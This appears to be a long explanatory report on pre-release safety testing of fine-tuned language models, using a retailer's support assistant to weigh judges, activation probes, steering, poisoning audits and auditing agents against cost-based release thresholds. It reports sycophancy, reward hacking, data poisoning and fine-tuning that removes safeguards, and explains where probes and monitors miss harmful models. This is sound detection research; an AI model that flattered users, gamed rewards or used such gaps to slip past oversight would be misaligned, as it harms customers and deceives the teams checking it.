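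The nearest thing to such a study is Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which covers OpenAI's own general models. The researchers removed the last reply from real ChatGPT conversations and had a candidate model write a new one. From the results, they forecast how often the model would misbehave after release, then checked the forecasts against real traffic. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses the method alongside targeted tests and testers' attempts to provoke bad behavior.

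The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The researchers could compare them with difficult test prompts in 13 cases where the frequency of a type of misbehavior changed by at least half. Predictions of the direction of change were correct in 12 of those cases using the forecasts and in seven using the test prompts. There was about as much test awareness in the simulated conversations as in real ones, and far less than in traditional evaluations.

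The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. That explanation is closer to a missing cue than to a shortage of samples, and the error occurred even though the conversations were real.

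The retailer could run a small version of this test by keeping 2,000 chats out of the training data. It would cut each chat off before an agent's reply and have the assistant write that reply. Real messages would contain most of the usual cues and few signs of a test. If the judge found no sycophancy, the upper bound on its rate in similar conversations would be 0.15% by the rule of three. The team would still need to write messages for rarer cues, such as the review threats.

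## Whether a shift in activations means a shift in character

A projection shift alone can't show that a fine-tuned model will give bad answers, so it can mislead a release team as easily as a clean judge score can. Suppose the support assistant's activations have moved 2.0 along the sycophancy direction. The assistant may represent sycophancy more clearly than the original model did, which would help it recognize flattery in a customer's message. Sycophancy may also be active, so that ordinary questions now produce activations like those of a model prompted to flatter. Or it may shape the answers, so that the assistant approves the hot wash.

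Shifts in activations are often linked to changes in behavior. According to VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic*, the 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors reported that personality changes after fine-tuning "strongly correlate" with movement along the matching vectors. But researchers often study this link with data that instills a trait very strongly. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), such data raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. The support chats would probably have a much weaker effect, which would be easier to confuse with other changes from fine-tuning.

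### Representing a trait without acting on it

Kumar and colleagues measured the gap between what a model represents and what it does. They gave Olmo-3-7B-Instruct 1,652 requests for personal advice and trained a probe on the activations at the last token of each request, before the model replied, to predict whether a human advisor had offered comfort, a challenge or practical help. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for the three approaches, was 65.4%. The model's own replies scored 30.8% on the same measure, which counted constructive versions of each approach. The gap was widest when the advisor had challenged the person. The probe identified 75% of those cases, but the model offered a constructive challenge in 5%.

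A probe can also find information that the model never uses. When Kumar and colleagues trained one on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before any layer processes them, it still reached 59.9%. Much of the information was therefore already in the wording of the request.

Fine-tuning can improve the representation while making the answers worse. A copy of the model trained to imitate human replies had the highest probe accuracy (67.8%) and the lowest reply score (23.4%). *DataShield* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning on harmless data moved models' activations toward both recognizing harm and complying with requests. The models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they complied more often. To a team that measured only the harm-recognition direction, the change would have looked like an improvement in safety.

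Activations and behavior can also change at different speeds. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning that suppresses behavior quickly while representations drift slowly. A probe may therefore detect a tendency that the model no longer shows.

### Traits that models express, suppress or resist

In July 2026, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, examined 53 traits in two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They built a direction for each trait, steered the model along it at increasing strengths, and had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits into three groups:

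- Natural traits scored at least 70 without steering, and steering added no more than 10 points.
- Steerable traits scored below 70 without steering and rose by at least 10 points.
- Intractable traits started below 70 and barely rose, or the model refused to write the examples needed to build a direction.

Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and one intractable one, while gpt-oss-20b had 29, 18 and six. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Sycophancy was steerable in both, so a model that seldom flatters people can still have a direction that makes it do so. Finding a sycophancy direction in the retailer's assistant is therefore not a cause for concern on its own.

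Failing to find a direction isn't reassuring either, because the model may still be able to produce the behavior. Zeng and colleagues couldn't build an "evil" direction from gpt-oss-20b with the usual method because the model refused to write evil answers. They built one from a publicly available fine-tuned version that was less likely to refuse, then used it to steer the original model. At the most effective setting, the original model's average score for evil reached about 62, although scores varied widely.

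Zeng and colleagues describe their claims as behavioral. They did not steer with random vectors of the same length, so they can't rule out that some of the increases came from disturbing the activations in general. One of the two models, gpt-oss-20b, also served as the judge.

### The drift that fine-tuned models share

Fine-tuning moves activations whatever the training data contain. In an early version of their experiments, Hunter and colleagues trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on examples of a different trait, and measured the shift in each copy's average activation on 50 neutral prompts. A single shared axis accounted for about 52% of the length of each shift. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed partly the same way, with cosine similarities from 0.09 to 0.84, even when the two traits were behavioral opposites.

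Shared drift can cause a false alarm if the trait direction overlaps with it. Suppose the support assistant's activations have moved a total distance of 10, of which 5.2 is along the drift axis, and the sycophancy direction has a cosine of 0.3 with that axis. Drift then contributes

5.2 × 0.3 = 1.56

to the projection shift. Of the measured 2.0, only 0.44 would be left for anything specific to the support chats.

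After Hunter and colleagues removed the drift by subtracting the shared axis, the shifts for behaviorally opposite traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs. Only one of six groups of related traits, the one concerning empathy, also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. These results suggest that a shift's overall direction is little help in identifying which trait the training taught. They don't rule out using a well-tested sycophancy direction, because the comparison used whole changes in activation, not projections onto trait directions.

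The retailer may see a different drift because the support assistant started from a model that could already answer questions. Qwen3-8B-Base had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, so part of the shared axis may reflect learning to answer questions at all.

Drift can also be a real change in behavior. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a chat model, on three datasets designed to teach no specific trait. On average, the resulting models refused slightly fewer harmful requests and showed somewhat less care for the user. Training on specific traits produced larger side effects of the same kind, which resembled a partial return to the model before chat training. If drift causes an alarm, the team would be wrong to conclude that its chats taught sycophancy, but the assistant may still have become worse in other ways.

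### Two readings of one model

The result can also depend on which model processes the text. For one advice model, Kumar and colleagues report a text term of −0.06 standard deviations and a model term of −0.63. Both are measured along the Assistant Axis, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduced as the direction for the default assistant character. Movement along it can be a useful warning, since the paper reports that deviations predict when models will slip into harmful or bizarre behavior.

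The text term compares the original model's activations on both sets of replies, which were almost equally assistant-like. This is unsurprising, because the fine-tuned model learned to imitate replies written by the original model.

The model term is computed by running both models on the fine-tuned model's replies, so it reflects only the changed parameters, but it is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues warn that it can include changes in how the model encodes information. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, for example, the average could move along the Assistant Axis without any change in the model's character. Such a move could also mean that the model has shifted away from its assistant role in a way these replies did not show, and the measurement alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

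The fixed reader did detect a change when the replies themselves had changed. For models trained to imitate human advice, it measured shifts of −0.48 to −0.54 along the Assistant Axis and about +2.4 standard deviations along a direction for impoliteness. In a separate study, human raters preferred the original model's advice to that of models trained this way.

The retailer's shift of 2.0, measured on the same neutral prompts in both models, also comes entirely from the changed parameters. The team should therefore have the original model process both models' answers to customers. If its activations are further toward sycophancy on the fine-tuned model's answers than on its own, the wording has changed, and a judge may be able to confirm it. If they aren't, the shift of 2.0 may reflect a change in encoding or a tendency that the sampled answers did not show.

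### When the direction itself moves

Researchers usually build a trait direction while the model plays its default assistant, but the support assistant has a name, a brand voice and a system prompt about returns. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that the direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, differed between personas. These differences corresponded to differences in how steering changed behavior and how well probes worked. A direction built from the default assistant may therefore give a false alarm or miss sycophancy when the model plays the retailer's character.

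Training can also rotate a direction in activation space. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared directions related to reasoning and memorization before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. The old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.45. If the same happened to the retailer's sycophancy direction, a movement of 2.0 along the new direction would measure 0.9 along the old one.

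In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within just 1,500 further training steps. The activations still contained the information, since mapping them back to the old activations fully restored the probes' performance. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the loss, so the rest required a more complex correction.

Other results are more encouraging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can keep working on a model trained on another model's outputs, even though the directions in its activations have rotated. It also cites a 2025 study by Shrivastava and Holtzman in which probes built on base language models often worked on the versions trained to follow instructions. A short fine-tuning run on support chats may damage the probes less than long reinforcement learning would,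 and the retailer can measure whether it does.

The team should rebuild the sycophancy direction in the fine-tuned assistant, using the system prompt customers will see, and compare it with the original. If the cosine similarity is high, the shift measured along the original direction is easier to trust. If it is low, the team should compute the shift along both directions and treat the result as inconclusive if the two disagree. Using only the new direction would mean no longer measuring the two models against the standard the team chose in advance.

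### Traits outside the measured direction

A small shift in the projection of a model's activations onto a direction is weak reassurance if that direction doesn't capture the unwanted behavior. For example, if the retailer built its direction from flattering answers, the direction might not capture the model's tendency to grant forbidden refunds.

Kumar and colleagues' advice models show that behavior can change substantially with little change in the reading along a direction. They used a probe to flag requests in which the person's account deserved a challenge. The original model pushed back constructively on 19% of the flagged requests, compared with 50% for the fine-tuned model that had produced the readings of −0.06 and −0.63. Yet the sycophancy reading of its replies changed by only −0.02 standard deviations. The model's behavior had improved in this case, but a change for the worse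 could go undetected in the same way.

They also tested how well two trait directions could sort the replies, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The sycophancy direction scored 0.57 at separating replies with a central challenge from those with none. The impoliteness direction scored 0.98 at identifying contempt. The retailer could run this check on answers its judge has already scored, including some in which people deliberately made the model give way. If the direction can't separate those answers from firm ones, the team can learn almost nothing from a small projection shift.

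Moskvoretskii and colleagues likewise describe persona vectors as summaries of a model's representations, not complete accounts of what causes its behavior. Other internal methods also have gaps. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that probes that rely on signs of internal conflict can miss a harmful model that has none. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) finds that internal checks that only observe a model can also pass one whose safe behavior is fragile.

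### Comparing the model with harmless fine-tunes

The most direct way to deal with shared drift is to measure it. The retailer can fine-tune several more copies of the original model on harmless conversations, with the same settings and the same amount of data, and measure each copy's projection shift. It then calculates

excess shift = assistant's projection shift − average projection shift of the harmless copies

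Suppose three harmless copies shift by 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, and the assistant shifts by 2.0. The copies' average is 1.6, so the assistant's excess shift is 0.4. But with only three copies, a 95% prediction interval for another harmless model would run from about 0.6 to 2.6, and 2.0 is well inside it. Even ten copies with the same average and spread would give an interval of about 1.1 to 2.1, which still includes 2.0. Ordinary fine-tuning might therefore produce a shift as large as the assistant's, even if that shift looked alarming on its own.

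The same comparison improves behavioral tests. Kaplan compared a model trained on harmful medical advice with one trained only on correct advice. On questions that tested for self-interest, the first model gave the aligned answer 84.5% of the time and the second 96.6%. The second model scored about the same as the original, so fine-tuning alone probably didn't cause the first model's lower score.

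Subtraction can also hide damage that all fine-tuned models share. In Kaplan's test of harmful requests, the original model refused 87% and the harmless copy 79%. This difference could be noise because the set of requests was small, but Hunter and colleagues also found fewer refusals after harmless training. If the retailer used the harmless copies as its standard for safety, it would accept a weaker assistant as normal. Comparing the assistant with harmless copies shows what the support chats changed, but to decide whether it is fit for customers, the team also needs to compare its answers with the original model's and with the team's own standard.

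### What clean references added to a poisoning audit

An October 2026 audit shows that reference models work best when they share the subject of the training data. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied a form of data poisoning in which an attacker adds examples so that a model inserts chosen content, such as a particular name, whenever it does one kind of task. They trained 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tried to identify each model's affected task among 141 candidates by ranking the tasks by how much fine-tuning had changed the model on them.

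| Signal | Comparison | Models with the affected task in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer activations | Original model | 25 of 108 |
| Attention outputs | Original model | 29 of 108 |
| Next-token probabilities, no internal access | Original model | 73 of 108 |
| Either internal signal | Original model and clean fine-tuned models | 108 of 108 |

Attention outputs are the part of a layer's output that draws on other tokens in the text. The first two internal signals performed worse than a method that used only the models' output probabilities. Once Sun and colleagues compared each change with the average change in clean fine-tuned models, the internal signals ranked the affected task in the top three every time.

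That is a large improvement in finding the task, but it doesn't show that the signal detects the poison. Sun and colleagues also trained clean models on three of the affected tasks, using the original answers. The attention signal with clean references ranked the task first in the clean models as well as the poisoned ones, so it was identifying what the models were trained on.

The test for poisoning was a search of the model's answers for recurring content that the original model never produced. Given the correct task, this search detected the poison in 64 of the 108 models. The complete audit without internal access already reported the correct task for 56, so perfect ranking of the tasks could add at most eight. Another internal method, for identifying individual answers that contained the planted content, scored 0.519, where guessing scores 0.5.

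This improvement required a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. An outside auditor often doesn't know the task or have clean data for it. The retailer knows the task and could, in principle, get clean data by using a judge model to select chats in which agents stayed firm. The team could then train reference copies on those chats. Each copy takes another training run, and ten would multiply the original training cost about tenfold. The selected chats would also have to cover complaints as difficult as those in the other chats. Otherwise, the reference copies would differ from the assistant in the kinds of complaints they were trained on as well as in sycophancy.

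### Testing whether the shift affects answers

Comparing against random directions takes less work, but it is a very weak test for projection shifts. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the projection of a vector of length L onto a random direction typically has size L/√4,096, or L/64. If the assistant's total shift has length 10, a typical random projection is about 0.16. The measured 2.0 would look extraordinary by comparison, even if most of it came from shared drift.

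Directions built from real activations are a harder test. The team could use directions for unrelated traits, such as humor. It could also shuffle the sycophantic and firm answers between the two groups before averaging each group, which keeps the ordinary variation in activations but removes the trait difference. If the assistant has moved about as far along these directions as along the sycophancy direction, the shift isn't specific to sycophancy.

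Steering can then test whether the shift affects answers, if the team steers by about as much as the activations shifted. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the averages for trait-eliciting and trait-suppressing prompts were 5 apart, so a shift of 2.0 is 0.4 of that distance. Zeng and colleagues steered by 0.5 to 2.5 times the corresponding distance in their experiments. Strong steering can show that a direction can cause sycophancy, but the assistant's actual shift may be too small to do so.

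The retailer could add 2.0 along the sycophancy direction to the original model's activations and run the usual test messages, then repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. If only the sycophancy direction made the model accept more false claims, the measured shift would be large enough to matter. The team could also subtract 2.0 from the assistant's activations along that direction. If the assistant became firmer with customers, the shift would probably be contributing to its behavior.

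When Kumar and colleagues steered their original advice model away from sycophancy, it gave constructive pushback in only 20% of the cases that warranted it, up from 16%. Steering along a direction built from examples of constructive pushback raised that rate to 39%, but unwarranted pushback also rose, from 1% to 5%. Some of their steering tests included items used to build the direction, so these figures may be optimistic. The retailer may get a clearer result from a direction built on answers that correct customers than from one built on the absence of flattery.

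Steering may also affect more than the named trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* suggests that persona vectors partly overlap with refusal. Its experiments added trait directions during training so that the model would learn less of each trait. This mostly improved safety, but not for sycophancy in a Llama model. The experiments used single runs, so they are better evidence that the problem can occur than of how often it does. The retailer should score refusals and ordinary helpfulness alongside sycophancy whenever it steers.

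If a shift of 2.0 has no more effect than a random vector, the team has less reason to worry about the situations it tested. But it can't rule out every effect, because fine-tuning changes many layers at once and steering at one layer reproduces only part of that change. The shift may also affect the model's response to a rare message, such as a threat to post a bad review, in ways that ordinary test messages don't reveal.

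## What false alarms and misses cost

Even after these checks, the retailer's team may not be sure whether the support assistant is sycophantic. The team then has to decide how likely sycophancy must be before it holds the assistant back. That depends on how bad it would be to block a sound assistant (a false alarm) or release a sycophantic one (a miss).

### Who pays for each mistake

| Mistake | Cost | Who bears it |
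|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Delayed release | The retailer, whose staff must keep answering every message, and customers who wait longer for replies |
| False alarm | Rejected fine-tuning job | The business that supplied the data, and the provider if that business leaves |
| False alarm | Wasted investigation | The team that searches for a fault that isn't there |
| False alarm | Ignored alerts | Users of later models, if reviewers stop taking flags seriously |
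| Miss | Bad answers | Customers, and the retailer if it compensates them |
| Miss | Recall | The developer, and any business that built a product on the model |
| Miss | Lost trust | The developer, and perhaps competitors whose models are sound |

Whoever sets the threshold rarely bears all the losses from false alarms and misses. A provider that blocks a sound model loses a fee, but its customer may lose weeks of work. A retailer that counts only its refunds will leave out the customer who ruins a coat and never complains. The team should include other people's losses, or it will choose a threshold that works well only for the retailer.

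### Hosted models and released weights

A miss does less harm if the developer can withdraw the model. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within about a day because the model ran on its own servers, though it couldn't undo the conversations people had already had. OpenAI also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a new model before launch, which limits how many people a miss can affect.

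A developer that publishes a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, gives up this control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the host of a closed model can send a fix to every user, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Websites can stop offering the file, which deters casual users, but determined users can still find copies. Businesses that build on the model also inherit its flaws and may never install a corrected version.

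In 2025, Google removed its open model Gemma from AI Studio, one of its services for developers, after the model invented criminal allegations against US Senator Marsha Blackburn. In her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. She is a party to the dispute, but her basic point is hard to contest, because removing a model from one service doesn't remove copies elsewhere.

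Developers have more reason to accept a delay when they can't reverse a release. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model for more safety tests. He explained that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Before the release in August, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger of its two open models for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking tasks to see what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model stayed below the company's threshold for high capability.

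The retailer can estimate the difference for its own assistant:

cost of bad answers = bad answers per day × days in use × cost per bad answer

Suppose a sycophantic assistant gives 200 bad answers a day, each costing the retailer and its customers an average of $10. If the team needs a week to notice the problem and a day to withdraw the assistant, the bad answers cost 200 × 8 × $10 = $16,000. If the retailer had published the weights and other shops with the same total traffic used them for 100 days, the cost would be $200,000.

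### The blocking threshold

The team can now work out how much evidence it needs. Let p be the probability that the assistant is sycophantic, given everything the team knows. C_false is the extra cost of blocking a sound assistant instead of releasing it, and C_miss is the extra cost of releasing a sycophantic assistant instead of blocking it.

If the team blocks the assistant, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it releases the assistant, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

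p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Adding p × C_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001) derived this threshold for any decision between two options in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If a false alarm would cost the retailer $8,000 in delay and extra work, and a miss would cost $16,000, the threshold is 8,000 / (8,000 + 16,000), or one in three. The team should then block an assistant with a 40% chance of being sycophantic, even though it is probably sound. Elkan gives a similar example, in which a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because fraud would cost much more than a mistaken refusal.

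If the weights are published and a miss costs $200,000, the threshold falls to 3.8%. For a medical triage model whose misses cost 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, it is about 0.1%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case can have its own threshold when costs vary, so a company with several fine-tuned models has no reason to use the same threshold for all of them.

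Elkan warns that people often measure costs from different starting points. For example, the $8,000 for delay and retraining doesn't belong in the cost of a miss (C_miss), because the retailer would pay it for a sycophantic assistant whether it blocked the launch or withdrew the assistant afterward. Including it would lower the threshold from 33% to 25%.

The formula also needs a real probability. As *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, a score that merely ranks cases from less to more suspicious isn't enough. A projection shift of 2.0 or a judge score of 41 has no fixed relation to the chance that the assistant is sycophantic. To get from a flag to a probability, the team needs three numbers:

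- b, the base rate, is the share of screened models that have the trait before any test.
- d, the detection rate, is the share of models with the trait that the test flags.
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the share of sound models that the test flags.

Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a flagged model has the trait:

p = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator counts correct flags, and the denominator counts all flags. The base rate affects p, and the consequences of false alarms and misses determine how high p must be.

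### An auditing agent for fine-tuning services

Few studies report detection and false-alarm rates for whole fine-tuned models. Egler, Schulman and Carlini report both in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (October 2025). They wanted to help providers catch customers who use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, without turning away legitimate customers.

The study covered eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones. The benign models were trained on general instructions, helpful answers, protein data, the Kashmiri language and insecure code written for teaching. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, then gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. That made 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones for each set of tools.

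The agent could inspect the training data, get summaries of it, question the original and fine-tuned models, and run Python code. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to what it had found in the data. It had no access to activations, so the study doesn't show whether internal signals would have worked better. Egler and colleagues leave that to future work.

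| Tools | Detection at 0% false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same plus data summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same plus summaries and Python (all tools) | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

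At a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent caught 19.4% of harmful models with the standard benchmark and 56.2% with the full set of tools. Access to the training data accounted for much of the improvement, because the agent could use it to decide what to ask. With the full set, the agent caught each of the eight models in at least some audits.

Here, however, 1% means one benign audit out of 100. Even if all 100 audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. They weren't independent, because they covered only five models, and repeating an audit on one model doesn't show how others would fare. For example, Sun and colleagues ran their poisoning audit on 48 clean models under three random seeds and got four false alarms in 144 tests. Three came from a single model, which had picked up the harmless habit of using the word "record" in almost every answer.

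Some of the agent's false alarms were also debatable. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful. An agent with better tools finds more of these borderline faults. Whether flagging one is a mistake depends on the provider's standard, so a provider should set that standard before it counts false alarms.

An audit that used only the training data and questions to the models cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average. Egler and colleagues had a second agent review ten such audits, investigate further and give its own score. This raised the detection rate at zero false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%, for a little over $10 if the second agent's work cost about as much as one audit. Investigating a flag is likely to cost more than the audits because it takes staff time and delays the customer.

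### How many flags are right

In the study, almost every flag was correct. At the cut-off that gave a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent flagged about 90 audits of harmful models and one of a benign model. But most of the audited models were harmful, and no provider would expect that of its customers' models.

Suppose a provider uses the agent with all its tools to screen 1,000 models, of which 10 are bad. The agent catches 10 × 0.562 ≈ 5.6 of the bad models and wrongly flags 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 of the sound ones, so only 5.6 / 15.5, or 36%, of its flags are right. Blocking every flagged model is then better than releasing them all only if a miss does at least 9.9 / 5.6 ≈ 1.8 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 10% of the models were bad instead of 1%, about 86% of the flags would be right.

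| Result per 1,000 models | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad models flagged | 5.6 of 10 | 56.2 of 100 |
| Sound models flagged | 9.9 of 990 | 9 of 900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 36% | 86% |
| Share of unflagged models that are bad | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Blocking flagged models pays if a miss costs at least | 1.8 false alarms | 0.16 false alarms |
| Blocking unflagged models also pays if a miss costs at least | 224 false alarms | 20 false alarms |

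The last row matters for dangerous uses. If the base rate is 1% and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should hold back even the models that pass, at least until it has better evidence. The same is true of the retailer's published assistant, where a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, if the base rate is 10%.

The retailer's own assistant, run on its own servers, has a cost ratio of 2. At a 1% base rate, a flag from a detector this good would barely justify blocking the assistant. But a base rate of 10% or more may be more realistic for models trained on chats in which agents gave way. Nobody has measured this rate, so the team should check whether its decision changes across a plausible range. Elkan shows how to convert a probability calculated at one base rate to another, if the test works equally well on both groups of models. It may not here, because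 Egler and colleagues measured their detection rate on models that somebody had deliberately made harmful, and they say that subtle, unintended damage from benign data remains hard to detect. Their agent also looked for safety failures, not sycophancy.

When bad models are rare, reducing false alarms makes flags more reliable than catching more bad models does. At a 1% base rate, if a detector caught every bad model but also flagged 1% of sound ones, about half of its flags would be correct. If it caught 56.2% of bad models but flagged only 0.1% of sound ones, 85% of its flags would be correct. The agent raised one false alarm in 100 audits, which doesn't rule out a true false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, only about one in ten of its flags would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to a projection shift, which can flag sound models because ordinary fine-tuning also moves activations.

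Axelsson made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small office whose computers log a million records a day, about 20 of them from real intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and only one in 100,000 of the harmless records, about a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson also cited research on industrial plants suggesting that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. In the 1% example, the share of the agent's flags that are false is higher, at 64%.

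Hospitals have more direct experience with this problem because their software warns doctors about drug allergies and other risks. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alerts can lead clinicians to dismiss alerts out of habit and overlook those that could prevent harm. It cites override rates above 90%. In one emergency department, *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found that doctors overrode 65,616 of 102,887 medication alerts, or 64%. Many of those overrides may have been sensible. But if a model provider's reviewers dismissed 64% of flags regardless of whether the flags were correct, the effective detection rate would fall from 56.2% to about 20%. Each false alarm therefore does more harm as the number of false alarms grows. The threshold formula leaves this out because it treats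 C_false as fixed.

### Why AUROC can pick the wrong detector

Many papers summarize a detector with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). To draw the curve, researchers move the cut-off from strict to lenient and plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under it is the average detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, and guessing scores 0.5. Donnelly and colleagues used AUROC for their test-recognition probes.

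A provider uses one cut-off and would never choose one that flagged half of its honest customers. Yet false-alarm rates above 50% get half the weight in the average, while rates from 0% to 1%, where a provider might want to operate, get a hundredth.

In the auditing study, the agent had an AUROC of 0.811 both with all its tools and without Python. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 56.2% of harmful models with Python and 4.2% without it. If the two ROC curves are straight between the reported points, the difference between them up to a 5% false-alarm rate adds only about 0.013 to the AUROC, which a small opposite difference at higher rates can cancel. Part of the gap in detection may be due to where the cut-offs fell, because the risk score has few possible values. With all the tools, lowering the cut-off from 10 to 9 raised detection from 6.2% to 56.2%.

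A detector with a higher AUROC can also catch fewer harmful models at a low false-alarm rate. The agent's AUROC was 0.849 with the training data alone, higher than with the full set of tools, but it caught only 23.1% of harmful models at a 1% false-alarm rate. A provider that chose by AUROC would catch about two of its 10 bad models instead of five or six.

It is better to compare detectors at the cut-offs the provider might use, with its own costs. With the training data, questions and adapted benchmark, the agent caught 45.3% of harmful models and raised no false alarms. At those rates, among 1,000 models with 10 bad ones, it would catch 4.5 and block no sound models. The full set of tools would catch 1.1 more but raise 9.9 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least nine times as much as a false alarm. At the retailer's ratio of 2, the smaller set is the better choice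 on these figures. The figures are uncertain, though, because the two false-alarm rates differ by a single audit, and no false alarms in 100 audits is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Newer detectors report much higher averages. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) examines how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights, and compares the changes with those in reference models. When 5% of the training served a harmful objective, it separated harmful models from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.995. That is an impressive result, but a detector with this AUROC could still miss half of the bad models at a 1% false-alarm rate. If it caught 50% at every false-alarm rate up to 1% and 100% beyond that, the area would be

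0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.995

It could even catch nothing at false-alarm rates below 0.5%. A provider that screens thousands of mostly sound models would need to know the detection rate in that range.

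## Rules for combining the two signals

Once a team has chosen a cut-off for each signal, it needs a rule for turning two results into one decision. Doctors face the same problem when they order two tests for one disease, and statisticians have studied several rules that would also suit a release team:

- Either: block the model if the judge or the internal signal flags it.
- Both: block it only if the judge and the internal signal both flag it.
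- Weighted score: convert the two results into one probability that the model is bad, and block it if that probability exceeds the cost threshold.
- Targeted test: if either signal flags the model, run a targeted test and let the result decide.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls the "either" rule "believe the positive" and the "both" rule "believe the negative". Compared with a single signal, "either" catches at least as many bad models but raises at least as many false alarms, while "both" raises no more false alarms but catches no more bad models.

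### A worked example

The rates in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for sycophancy. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 fine-tuned models, of which 10 are bad. The judge flags 60% of the bad models and 2% of the sound ones. The internal signal flags 80% of the bad models and 10% of the sound ones.

Suppose also that the errors are independent. Among bad models, the judge's misses then say nothing about which ones the internal signal will miss, and the same holds for false alarms among sound models. The rates for the "either" rule are

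detection = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.92

false alarms = 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.118

Requiring both signals flags 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the bad models and 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2% of the sound ones. Suppose that a targeted test catches 90% of the bad models and wrongly fails 2% of the sound ones. If the provider runs it on every model flagged by at least one signal, it catches 0.92 × 0.9 ≈ 83% of the bad models and wrongly blocks 0.118 × 0.02 ≈ 0.24% of the sound ones.

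| Rule | Bad models caught, of 10 | Sound models wrongly blocked, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Internal signal alone | 8.0 | 99.0 |
| Either | 9.2 | 116.8 |
| Both | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Targeted test of every flagged model | 8.3 | 2.3 |

The targeted test catches 3.5 more bad models than "both" and wrongly blocks only 0.4 more sound ones, but the provider has to run it on 126 models. If a miss costs $16,000 and a false alarm $8,000, as they do for the retailer, the targeted test saves about $53,000 before the cost of running it. It is therefore worth using if each run costs less than about $420.

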